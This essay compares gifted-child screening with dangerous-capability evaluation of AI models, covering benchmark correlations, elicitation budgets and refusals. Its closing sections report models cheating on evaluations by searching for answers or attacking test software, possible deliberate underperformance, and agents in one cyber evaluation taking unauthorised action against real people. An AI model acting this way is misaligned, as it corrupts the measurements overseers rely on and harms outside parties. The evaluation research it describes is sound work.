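Stanley's team found these groups at different times over about a decade, so something other than ability may have changed between them. Jonathan Wai, Lubinski and Benbow therefore compared people within the first two groups. The top quarter had averaged 620 on the mathematics test and the bottom quarter 455. More than 20 years later, the top quarter was ahead in doctorates, incomes, patents and tenured posts at the 50 leading American universities. The 2021 review reports the same pattern for more than 2,300 people over more than 25 years, and its outcomes include scientific and literary publications.

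A high score may itself have helped a child succeed, by giving access to fast-paced summer courses and later a better university. Park, Lubinski and Benbow partly addressed this in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, which followed 1,586 people from the top 1%. Among those with the same level of degree, people with higher scores at age 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Other advantages, such as family wealth, could still explain some of the difference.

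The gains are clearer in some comparisons than in others. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*, by Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, reports that about 4.1% of people in the top 1% had tenure at a major research university four decades after selection. Among people in the top one in 10,000, the figure was 7.5% for Stanley's group but only 4.3% for a similar group from Duke University, though both groups had about a decade less to earn tenure.

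On balance the threshold view is wrong, but its supporters have a point about individuals, whose outcomes the scores predict only weakly. Half of those who scored at least 700 earned a doctorate, against 30% of those who scored at least 500. If the two groups were equal in size, the correlation would be only about 0.20. Around 85% of Stanley's ablest group had no patent. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues found that by their mid-30s this group had done about as well as students from top science graduate programmes. The graduate students held more patents, probably because they had already chosen careers in which people file them.

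The timing of the test also mattered, because by the end of high school both the top and the bottom quarter scored close to the SAT's maximum. A researcher using those later scores would have found little connection with adult success, and might have mistaken the test's ceiling for a threshold above which more ability makes no difference.

### Benchmark correlations among frontier models

AI benchmarks usually rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and its short summary gives 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. Epoch AI warns that these figures depend on which models took the tests. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. A quiz about hacking could therefore correlate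 very well with real hacking ability across those six years and still be no help in comparing two models released this month.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, tried to separate time from other reasons for agreement between benchmarks. Among 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, the single dimension that best explains why the scores rise and fall together. Adjusting for date cut this factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval for that fall includes zero.

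If two benchmarks each correlated with release date as strongly as Zhu's main factor does, a correlation of 0.79 between them would drop to about 0.58 among models released at the same time, which would still be useful. Zhu also describes Ryan Kearns's analysis of older models, in which removing the effect of scale lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

Correlations are much weaker in groups with a much narrower range of scores. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, with scores on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. The correlation across 34 models from ten developers was 0.72. The top five models at coding were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench but 9.1 points apart on GPQA. On Amin's fitted line, a coding lead of 1.3 points predicts a science lead of 0.7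 points, but models' science scores typically fall about eight points from the line. So even if the relationship between the two skills is unchanged, we should expect a correlation of only about 0.03 among five models with coding scores this close together.

When models are similar in general capability, narrower abilities account for a larger share of the remaining differences between them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component in benchmark scores and a second, barely detectable one, which roughly separated models that are good at working with tools but weak at vision and mathematics from the rest. This second component hardly matters when comparing models of very different ages, but it might determine which of two closely matched models is more dangerous.

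A fall in correlation caused by range restriction can also look like growing specialisation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 between four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 0.43 among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that newer models have become more specialised. But under Thorndike's formula, the whole fall would also occur if the newer models' scores were about 4.3 times less spread out. Several of the benchmarks were close to saturated by then, which would narrow the spread. Four models are far too few to tell which explanation is right, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

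Restricting the range of one test can shrink a correlation but not reverse it, so the reversal that *BenchScope* (2026) reports needs another explanation. Scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about stories) had a correlation of about +0.5 among open-weight models of widely varying size, but −0.68 among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Larger models tend to be better at both, which hides the negative correlation among models of similar size. Perhaps training a model heavily on mathematics makes it worse at reasoning about stories.

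Evaluators can also create such a conflict when they select models by overall score. If two skills have a correlation of 0.70 among all examinees, their correlation is about −0.29 among those in the top 1% for the sum of the two. Anyone who reached the top 1% with a modest score on one skill must have an extremely high score on the other. Someone who studies only the top models on a general index may therefore wrongly conclude that hacking skill comes at the expense of biology.

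A weak correlation among frontier models is therefore a poor reason to discard a proxy. If the correlation is 0.30 among models half as spread out as all current ones, Thorndike's formula gives 0.53 for the full range. The formula is only approximate here, because models reach the frontier through recent methods and large budgets more than through any single test score. But a developer could still reasonably give the proxy weight when a small, cheap model scores far below the leaders. To compare two flagship models a few points apart, the developer would need evidence from models of about the same age, the comparison Zhu also recommends to buyers.

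### Biology benchmarks and work in a laboratory

For biological weapons, the outcome of interest is often what a person can do with a model's help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices hard problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use leading models of mid-2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had attempted four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice, so a model's own score often overstated what these users could achieve with it.

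Results in the laboratory were much less impressive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked on tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models that the researchers had chosen for their strong scores on biology benchmarks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

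So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that interval is just below the bottom of the interval for computer-based problems, although the two trials measured different things. Still, people with AI tended to get further through the steps and were somewhat better at growing cells.

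Part of the gap probably comes from what the benchmarks leave out. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The gap can be large even between tasks that sound alike. Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure* that a model able to find errors planted in a published protocol may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed.

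These trials don't show whether a higher benchmark score means more help. Each compared people who had a similar set of leading models with people who had none, so the models varied little in strength. To measure the correlation, researchers would need to give different groups models of very different strengths. Even then, a strong correlation might come mostly from the difference between old and new models. Today's models are also much stronger than those of mid-2025, so the low completion rate that Hong and colleagues found is weak evidence about what a novice could do now.

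### When the extremes diverge

Suppose a proxy has no chance error and a correlation of 0.70 with the target ability. If a model scores 3 standard deviations above average on the proxy, the best estimate of its target ability is 0.70 × 3, or 2.1 standard deviations above average. Models with that proxy score vary around 2.1 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.49), or 0.71, so only about 10% of them exceed 3 on the target.

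The arithmetic resembles the regression to the mean described earlier, but repeating the test won't help, because the proxy accurately measures a different ability. Gregory Lewis gives an example in *Why the tails come apart* (2015). Height helps in basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but thousands of American men taller than that don't play in the NBA.

The same thing happened in Lewis Terman's study of gifted children, which began in the 1920s. Terman selected participants with a largely verbal version of the Stanford-Binet. Two boys who fell below his cutoff, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, later won Nobel Prizes in physics. Lubinski and Benbow think a test of mathematical reasoning would have found both. They estimate that modern talent searches, which test mathematical and verbal reasoning, still miss about half of the children in the top 1% for spatial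 ability.

Missed cases are the greater worry for an AI developer. A model that is 3 standard deviations above average on the target has an expected proxy score of only 2.1, and about a 90% chance of scoring below 3. To catch 95% of such models, a developer would need a proxy cutoff of about 0.9. If scores followed a bell curve, that cutoff would flag 18% of examinees to find an ability that about one in 740 has. The 18% figure does not apply to AI models, but developers would still need a cutoff well below 3.

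Adding a second proxy can help a lot if it measures something different. Suppose two proxies each have a correlation of 0.70 with the target and 0.50 with each other. A model that scores 3 on both has an expected target score of 2.8 and about a 37% chance of exceeding 3. If only one of the scores is known, the chance is 10%. If the two proxies have a correlation of 0.90 with each other, a model that scores 3 on both has just a 13% chance. A second multiple-choice test on viruses would probably correlate about that strongly with the first. A developer would likely learn more by asking the model to plan an experiment and then work out why the experiment failed.

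## Screening before testing

People often use a cheap proxy to choose who takes an expensive test. Women have regular mammograms, and doctors order a biopsy only for those whose scans look suspicious. Many American schools find gifted children in the same way, giving the full test to those someone has referred. In a 2012–13 survey, 20 of the 33 states that described how schools usually identified gifted pupils mentioned referrals from teachers, and 19 mentioned referrals from parents.

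If a teacher nominates an ordinary child, the test will probably reveal the error. But an exceptional child whom the teacher passes over never takes the test, so improving the test won't help identify that child.

### How a nomination stage loses children

McBee, Peters and Miller, whose figures for a single test appear earlier, extended the bivariate normal model to two stages. Each child now has a true score and an observed score on both the nomination and the test. A teacher who just writes down some names gives no scores, but the model assumes that the teacher ranks the class informally and names everyone above a certain level. Sensitivity becomes:

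sensitivity = P(nominated, and observed and true test scores both above the cutoff) / P(true test score above the cutoff)

The result depends mostly on the nomination cutoff and on the nomination's validity, meaning the correlation between nomination scores and test scores. If a teacher nominates the most creative children for a test of reasoning, the nominations have low validity, however consistent they are. Reliability matters mainly because it limits validity, which cannot exceed √(nomination reliability × test reliability). If the nomination's reliability is 0.50 and the test's is 0.95, the correlation can be at most 0.69.

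McBee, Peters and Miller applied the model to a published rating scale that teachers fill in for each child. Its scores have a correlation of 0.48 with the Cognitive Abilities Test, which David Lohman wrote, and 0.73 with another ability test. The table shows what to expect in a school of 1,000 children that is looking for its top 100, using a test with a reliability of 0.95:

| Nomination cutoff | Children tested | Found if correlation is 0.48 | Found if correlation is 0.73 |
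|---|---|---|---|
| No nomination | 1,000 | 84 | 84 |
| 50th percentile | 500 | 71 | 82 |
| 70th percentile | 300 | 56 | 74 |
| 80th percentile | 200 | 44 | 64 |
| 90th percentile | 100 | 28 | 45 |

With the weaker correlation and both cutoffs at the 90th percentile, sensitivity falls from 0.84 to 0.28. In the same model, teachers nominate only about 32 of the 100 gifted children and the test misses four of those, so even a perfect test would find only 32 instead of 28. A school that skipped nominations and gave every child a mediocre test, with a reliability of 0.70, would find 60.

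The school may not notice that screening has missed gifted children. Only three of the 31 children it admits are there by mistake, compared with 16 out of 100 if everyone takes the test. Teachers would see a small class of very able pupils and might conclude that the selection worked well.

A strict nomination misses even more of the children a school is looking for when the ability is rarer. If the school wanted the top 1% and teachers nominated the 1% they rated highest, only about 13 of every 100 children in the true top 1% would reach the test. If teachers instead nominated the half they rated highest, about 93 would, because a child far above the rest can be underrated and still come out above average.

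Teachers asked to name "gifted" children probably apply a high cutoff without realising it, so McBee, Peters and Miller suggest asking them to name everyone above average. They regard 0.70 as about the highest correlation to expect between teachers' judgments and test scores. At that level, a school willing to miss 5% of the children the test would have found has to test the 47% whom teachers rate highest. With a correlation of 0.50 it has to test 70%, and with 0.90 only about 20%.

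### Universal screening in Florida

These results come from a mathematical model, but one large Florida school district tried universal screening. In *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, Card and Giuliano (2016) used the district's records for about 78,000 third-graders at 140 schools.

Florida required an IQ of 130 for gifted status, or 116 for pupils who were still learning English or who qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches. At first, the district relied on parents and teachers to refer children for an IQ test. In spring 2005, it began giving every second-grader a nonverbal reasoning test, which took less than an hour in the classroom. Children who scored at least 130, or 115 if they were disadvantaged, could then take the full IQ test. Parents and teachers could still refer others, and the IQ requirements stayed the same.

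Card and Giuliano compared the two year groups before the change with the two after it. The share of third-graders with gifted status rose from 3.3% to 5.5% overall, from 1.4% to 4.3% among disadvantaged children, and from 5.1% to 6.6% among the rest. After adjusting for the existing trend, they found that the odds of gifted status rose by 174% for disadvantaged children and by 11% for the others, though the 11% rise could be due to chance.

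The screening very probably caused the increase. In similar Florida schools outside the district, the gifted share barely changed over the same years. The district ran short of money in the recession, cut its funding for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010. By 2011 the gifted share had returned to its level before the screening.

The disadvantaged children whom the screening added had an average IQ of about 124, the same as those whom parents and teachers would have referred anyway. A fifth of the added children scored 130 or more, enough to qualify without the lower standard. But they scored lower than the referred children on the state's reading and mathematics tests. Parents and teachers seem to have been looking for good schoolwork, which is related to IQ, while the second stage measured IQ itself.

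We can roughly estimate from these figures how much the old system missed. Without the screening, between 1.4% and 1.8% of disadvantaged children would have had gifted status, depending on whether we allow for the trend. So referral alone found 33–42% of the disadvantaged children that referral and screening found together. Its true sensitivity was probably lower, because the screening must have missed some gifted children too.

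The study covers one district with unusually strict IQ requirements. Card and Giuliano think the nonverbal test and the lower cutoff for disadvantaged children may also have contributed to the result. A district that screened everyone with a higher cutoff, or with a test that required good English, might gain much less.

### Requiring both tests or accepting either

The Florida district let a child take the IQ test after either a good screening score or a referral. An ordinary nomination stage is stricter, because the child has to pass both the nomination and the test. In *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, McBee, Peters and Waterman call these the "or" and "and" rules and compare them with a "mean" rule, which averages the scores.

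Suppose two tests each catch 80% of the examinees who are truly above the cutoff, and that their errors are independent. If examinees must pass both tests, the pair catches 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of those above the cutoff. If passing either test is enough, the pair misses only those who fail both, which is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so it catches 96%.

Errors are rarely independent. If both tests are in English, a girl who reads English poorly may fail both for the same reason. The next table compares the rules for 10,000 examinees, of whom 100 are truly above the cutoff. Each test wrongly passes 5% of the other 9,900. In the last two columns, the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.5, both among the 100 and among the rest.

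| Rule | Found, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Found, correlated errors | False alarms, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 80 | 495 | 80 | 495 |
| Pass both | 64 | 25 | 72 | 260 |
| Pass either | 96 | 965 | 88 | 730 |

Correlation between the two tests reduces the gap between the rules from 32 examinees to 16. If the tests always failed the same people, the rules would give identical results and the second test would be a waste of money.

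Accepting a pass on either of two tests nearly doubles the false alarms from a single test when the tests' errors are independent. That may be too many for a school with 100 places, but it matters much less if passing only leads to another test.

Real rules often fall between "and" and "or". A child with an independent 80% chance of meeting each criterion would satisfy South Carolina's requirement of two out of three about 90% of the time, and Georgia's three out of four about 82% of the time. The mean rule has the advantage of counting near misses. With a cutoff of 130, a boy who scores 134 and 128 fails the "and" rule by two points but passes the mean rule with an average of 131.

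An AI developer that uses the "and" rule, adding safeguards only if a model does well on both a virology quiz and a simulated laboratory task, will miss more dangerous models than one that adds them if the model does well on either.

### Which models and which dangers get a full test

AI developers also use a first stage, although they don't always call it that. Anthropic's May 2025 policy explicitly set out two stages, a "Preliminary Assessment" followed by a "Comprehensive Assessment".

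The version that took effect in July 2026 relies on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A model that stays inside the company needs one if it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. This second trigger excludes chemical and biological weapons, presumably because outsiders cannot use an internal model. The policy sets no score for "significantly more capable", so the cutoff is a matter of judgment.

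General capability also affects how Anthropic assesses the models it does test. In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in several risk areas but noted that the model did not advance its frontier, because larger models were already more capable. A month later, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the alignment section for Anthropic's November model as an update written "as a delta", meaning a change from an earlier assessment.

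This saves a lot of repeated work and is sensible when a new model is weaker than an old one in every relevant capability. It is less safe when the new model has a narrow talent that its general score does not show.

A series of small improvements could also get past the screen. Suppose "significantly more capable" meant five points higher on a general index, and each release gained three points and received a short public analysis. No release would be five points above the last model analysed, but four releases would add 12 points. Anthropic also publishes a broader risk report every three to six months, which is a safeguard against this because it covers all its publicly available models.

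Choosing which dangers to test for is also a screening stage. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, but for now its evaluations under that threshold cover only AI research. Anthropic chose AI research because it suits current models, is easier to assess, and could by itself make the other dangers arrive sooner. The last is a good reason to test AI research first. The second has more to do with the tests than with the danger, and a model unexpectedly gifted at robotics research would not get a dedicated test of that ability.

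Other developers' choices may raise similar questions. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, 11 other companies have adopted comparable frameworks, which have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

A third kind of screen would use a cheap benchmark to decide whether to pay for expert testing. Anthropic's current policy sets no fixed score for this, and the company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. But some selection is hard to avoid. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran would take nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time if all 153 people attended every session, which is too many to repeat for each new model.

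A hypothetical example, with invented numbers, shows what such a trigger could do. A developer pays for an expert trial only if a model scores at least 70% on a biology quiz. Of the models truly above the weapons threshold, 60% would reach that score, and the trial would identify 90% of those:

sensitivity = 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

This is McBee, Peters and Miller's formula split into its two stages, and it works even if models don't follow a bell curve. A perfect trial would raise sensitivity only to 0.60. Keeping the same trial but lowering the quiz cutoff until 95% of the dangerous models passed would raise it to about 0.86. The true figure might be a little lower, because the trial could have more trouble identifying the additional dangerous models that pass. Even so, the developer would gain far more from a more lenient quiz than from a better trial.

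### Dividing a limited budget

A developer must also decide how severe a danger to test for. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a theoretical model of this choice. They rank dangers by severity on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assume that tests never detect a danger above an AI system's real level. Tests at or below that level detect the danger at a rate that depends on how much the evaluators have invested in tests of that severity. The evaluators then estimate the system's level as the most severe danger that any test has detected.

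This is an "either" rule with a very large number of tests, since one detection above the threshold is enough. If the detection rate is constant:

chance of missing the crossing = e^(−detection rate × distance above the threshold)

In the main example, the threshold is level 5. The weaker set of tests corresponds to a rate of about 0.5, and the stronger set to about 2. When a model reaches level 10, even the weaker tests have only an 8% chance of having missed the crossing. But detection may come late. At level 6, just past the threshold, the weaker tests have a 61% chance of having missed it, and the stronger tests have a 14% chance.

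Bova and colleagues then suppose that funding runs out and the detection rate falls to 0.1 beyond level 6, where there are few tests. The weaker tests now have about a 40% chance of never detecting the crossing, and the stronger ones about 10%. If the threshold itself lies in that range, both have more than an 80% chance of missing it. Good tests of mild dangers cannot make up for this, because they don't measure whether a model has gone further.

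Bova and colleagues recommend dividing tests between severe dangers and those close to what current models can do, although the formula seems to favour putting all the testing just above the threshold. Suppose a developer can test at a rate of 0.5 across all ten levels. Moving all of that testing to the stretch between 5 and 6 would raise the rate there to 5 and cut the chance of missing a model at level 6 from 61% to less than 1%. But without tests for milder dangers, the developer would get no warning that models were approaching the threshold, and would not notice if they became harmful before reaching it.

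That advice seems right, though the percentages are only illustrations. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to work out detection rates from real evaluations by two testing organisations. Their model also assumes that there are no false alarms and that failing one test doesn't change the chance of failing another. But a poor prompt can spoil a whole set of tests at once, so the real chance of missing a dangerous model is probably higher than the formula gives.

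A limited budget is also the best argument for screening. In the school of 1,000 children, with the correlation of 0.48, lowering the nomination cutoff from the 90th to the 80th percentile requires 100 more tests and finds 16 more children, or about six tests for each additional child found. Going from the 50th percentile to testing everyone requires 500 more tests and finds only 13 more, or about 38 tests for each. A school could reasonably stop at the 50th percentile and spend the money saved on teaching.

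The argument for screening first fails when the second stage is cheap. McBee, Peters and Miller point out that some group ability tests cost about as much per child as teacher rating forms, and recommend dropping the nomination stage in such cases. The equivalent for AI would be to run every inexpensive automated test on every new model, and to screen models only before trials that need many people or scarce experts.

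Testing some of the candidates a screen rejects can show whether it works. In the school with the strict nomination cutoff, about 68 of the 100 children the school is looking for are among the 900 whom teachers did not nominate. A random sample of 100 from those 900 would contain seven or eight of them, enough to show that the nominations were failing. An AI developer has too few models to sample this way, but it could occasionally give the full trial to a model that narrowly failed the screen.

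## Test conditions that push scores down or up

Some errors do not average out. A girl who reads English poorly loses points at every sitting, and a boy whose tutor has shown him similar questions gains them at every sitting. Two extra terms in the equation from classical test theory keep track of such errors:

X = T − U + B + E

X and E mean the same as before. U is ability that the test failed to bring out, and B is an undeserved gain. T here is the score the girl would average on a test that brought out all her ability and gave her no undeserved help, whereas classical theory would include U and B in the true score.

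If a school averages her scores on n equivalent tests, the typical size of the chance error shrinks by a factor of √n, while U and B stay the same. Suppose her T is 135, poor English lowers her scores by 10 points, the cutoff is 130 and the standard error is 4.7. She has about a 15% chance of reaching the cutoff on one test, but averaging four tests cuts that to less than 2%. Without the language problem, averaging four tests would raise her chance from 85% to 98%.

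Reliability does not reveal conditions that lower a child's score at every sitting. Suppose half the children lose 10 points each time, regardless of their ability. On the test with a reliability of 0.90, these losses raise the stable variance from 202.5 to 227.5 and the total variance from 225 to 250. Reliability rises to 0.91, because a stable loss affects it in the same way as a stable difference in ability.

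### Hidden ability and coached scores in children

American schools try to reduce U for children who are still learning English by giving them bilingual dictionaries, reading questions aloud or allowing more time. *Are Accommodations for English Learners on State Accountability Assessments Evidence-Based?* (Rios, Ihlenfeldt and Chavez, 2020) pooled 26 studies and found an average gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 points on an IQ scale. *The Effects of Test Accommodations for English Language Learners* (Li and Suen) found a nearly identical gain, 0.157, and showed that the effect depended on how well the children knew English. The language problem may lower scores by far more than these accommodations raise them, since aids such as a dictionary don't fully make up for not knowing the language.

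A disability can also hide high ability. Psychologists call gifted children with a disability "twice-exceptional". As *Artificial intelligence and twice-exceptional (2e) learners in educational settings* explains, the disability lowers the child's scores while the giftedness makes up for some of the disability, so a school may notice neither. *The Two Sides of Cognitive Masking* (2022) pooled 15 studies of 2,106 people. Gifted people with a learning disability scored 0.62 standard deviations lower on overall IQ than other gifted people, and 0.75 lower on processing speed. Some of that gap may be a real difference in ability. But the gap could also understate the effect of masking, because the studies probably missed children whose disability hid their giftedness completely.

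It can be hard to tell whether help removes something that was pushing a score down or adds something that pushes it up. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation* (Buzick and Stone, 2014) found that reading a test aloud raised the reading scores of students with disabilities by 0.56 standard deviations, with smaller gains in mathematics. Reading a mathematics test aloud is easy to defend, but on a reading test, the adult may be doing part of what the test is supposed to measure. One check is to give the same help to children without disabilities. If they gain as much, the help has probably made the test easier for everyone.

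Coaching has effects of a similar size. Hao, Baird and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests*, pooled 28 experiments and quasi-experiments and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.42. That is about four IQ points, which matters a great deal at a high cutoff. If everyone in a group gained that much, the share scoring above 130 would rise from 2.3% to 4.1%. The gain may also differ by ability. In one study that Hao and colleagues review, commercial coaching for a medical admissions test raised nonverbal reasoning scores for more able students and lowered them for weaker students.

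People tend to score higher when they retake a test, especially if the questions are the same. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, people who retake a cognitive test gain 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on average with the identical form and 0.22 to 0.23 with an alternate one. If the new questions differ only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as with identical ones. Some of the gain remains after several years.

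Some of these gains are deserved. Hao and colleagues discuss four possible explanations, which are familiarity with the format, tricks such as eliminating wrong answers, knowledge or skills specific to the test, and better general reasoning. In the terms used here, familiarity mostly removes U, tricks add B, and real learning raises T. A school that sees only a higher score can't tell which of these raised it, and a tutored child who scores 134 may have gained a little from each.

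### Set-up and computing budget

Evaluators of AI models try to reduce U through elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget they use to bring out a model's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that models that fail without tools often succeed with a better set-up, and argues that a capability claim that omits the set-up is only a claim about a testing configuration.

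Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much the scaffold alone can change a model's score. Five models attempted the same 139 questions, which required work such as web research and reading files. Each model used three scaffolds: a simple loop of reasoning and acting, one that planned first, and one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only six points, some of which is probably chance, because random variation alone tends to produce a gap between the best and worst of three scores.

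The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software defect spoiled. The defect mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds, so counting those runs as failures cut the gap to 14 points. The simple scaffold also had somewhat different tools, which may account for part of the gap. The results contradicted Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

Evaluators also vary in how much effort they put into elicitation. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting paper by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with more. In its original time-horizon work, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models, and less on the others. METR treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

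Computing budgets are easier to study, because an evaluator can raise them step by step. The usual unit is the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) went well past the usual budgets and let models submit answers repeatedly:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
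|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. That explanation does not apply to HealthBench, where scores barely rose with a budget more than 600 times larger.

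Models score higher on hacking tests when they can use more tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of one set of hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. They needed at least 30 million to complete a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months.

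A small token budget limits scores much as a test ceiling does. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. An evaluator who stops every attempt at a few million tokens makes the long tasks practically impossible to finish, but they still count as failures. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. An evaluator who keeps an old limit therefore underestimates a new model's ability by more than its predecessor's.

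Some elicitation can raise scores too much, as reading aloud can. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when the evaluators told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Whether that feedback is fair depends on the threat. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, so a hacking test should include that feedback. A novice growing a virus may wait days for a result and still not know which step went wrong.

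### Refusals and versions without safeguards

A model that refuses a dangerous question gets no marks for it, even if it could have answered correctly. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly. Its raw score is 36%, while its score on the questions it answered is 60%. The second figure is a better estimate of the model's ability only if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest. They may well be harder, and they are probably the most important ones.

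Evaluators therefore ask developers for versions of a model without safeguards. Attackers may find prompts that get around the safeguards, and developers switch off some safeguards for trusted customers, so ruling out a danger because the model refuses is only as reliable as the safeguards. OpenAI gave METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological risks, versions of its models that it calls "railfree".

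SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much refusals can vary between versions of one model. In one test, an agent tries to get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. An early version with the separate biological filters switched off refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The railfree version scored 69.8% on the same test. Testing only the updated version would have measured its safeguards and revealed nothing about this ability.

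Refusals can also be hard to count. SecureBio found that the early version sometimes replaced a dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. This reduces the immediate danger, but the same advice might work with the original sequence.

Removing safeguards makes the test itself riskier. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber evaluation in which agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. Some agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

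A model might also underperform on purpose, or behave differently when it recognises a test.

### Known answers and cheating

For a model, the closest equivalent to retaking an identical test is answering questions that were in its training data. Starace used questions with public answers, and the models could search the web. Starace planned a further run on questions with secret answers but did not carry it out, so the absolute scores are somewhat uncertain. The comparison between the three scaffolds is less affected, because a model's memory is the same under each.

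SecureBio gave GPT-6.2 Astra its virology test and an updated version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. The model scored about 61% on each, so shortcuts probably account for little of its score. The similar scores are weaker evidence against memorisation if the two versions share much of their content, because the retest studies with children suggest that changing a question's surface details does not remove the advantage of having seen it.

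Models can also cheat during a test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts as cheating any action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, such as searching online for the solution or attacking the evaluation software. All five models in the study tried it, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the models afterwards was little use, because they called their actions wrong less than half the time. AISI also has people read the transcripts and believes that undetected cheating has not inflated its published scores, though it can't be certain.

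Even when evaluators catch the cheating, they have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
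| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure adds to U if the model could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success adds to B if the model could not have. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that the estimate most depended on. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than 16 months of progress at METR's latest doubling time, and more attempts of the same kind would not close it.

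METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. That judgment is reasonable, but the time-horizon test contributed very little to it.

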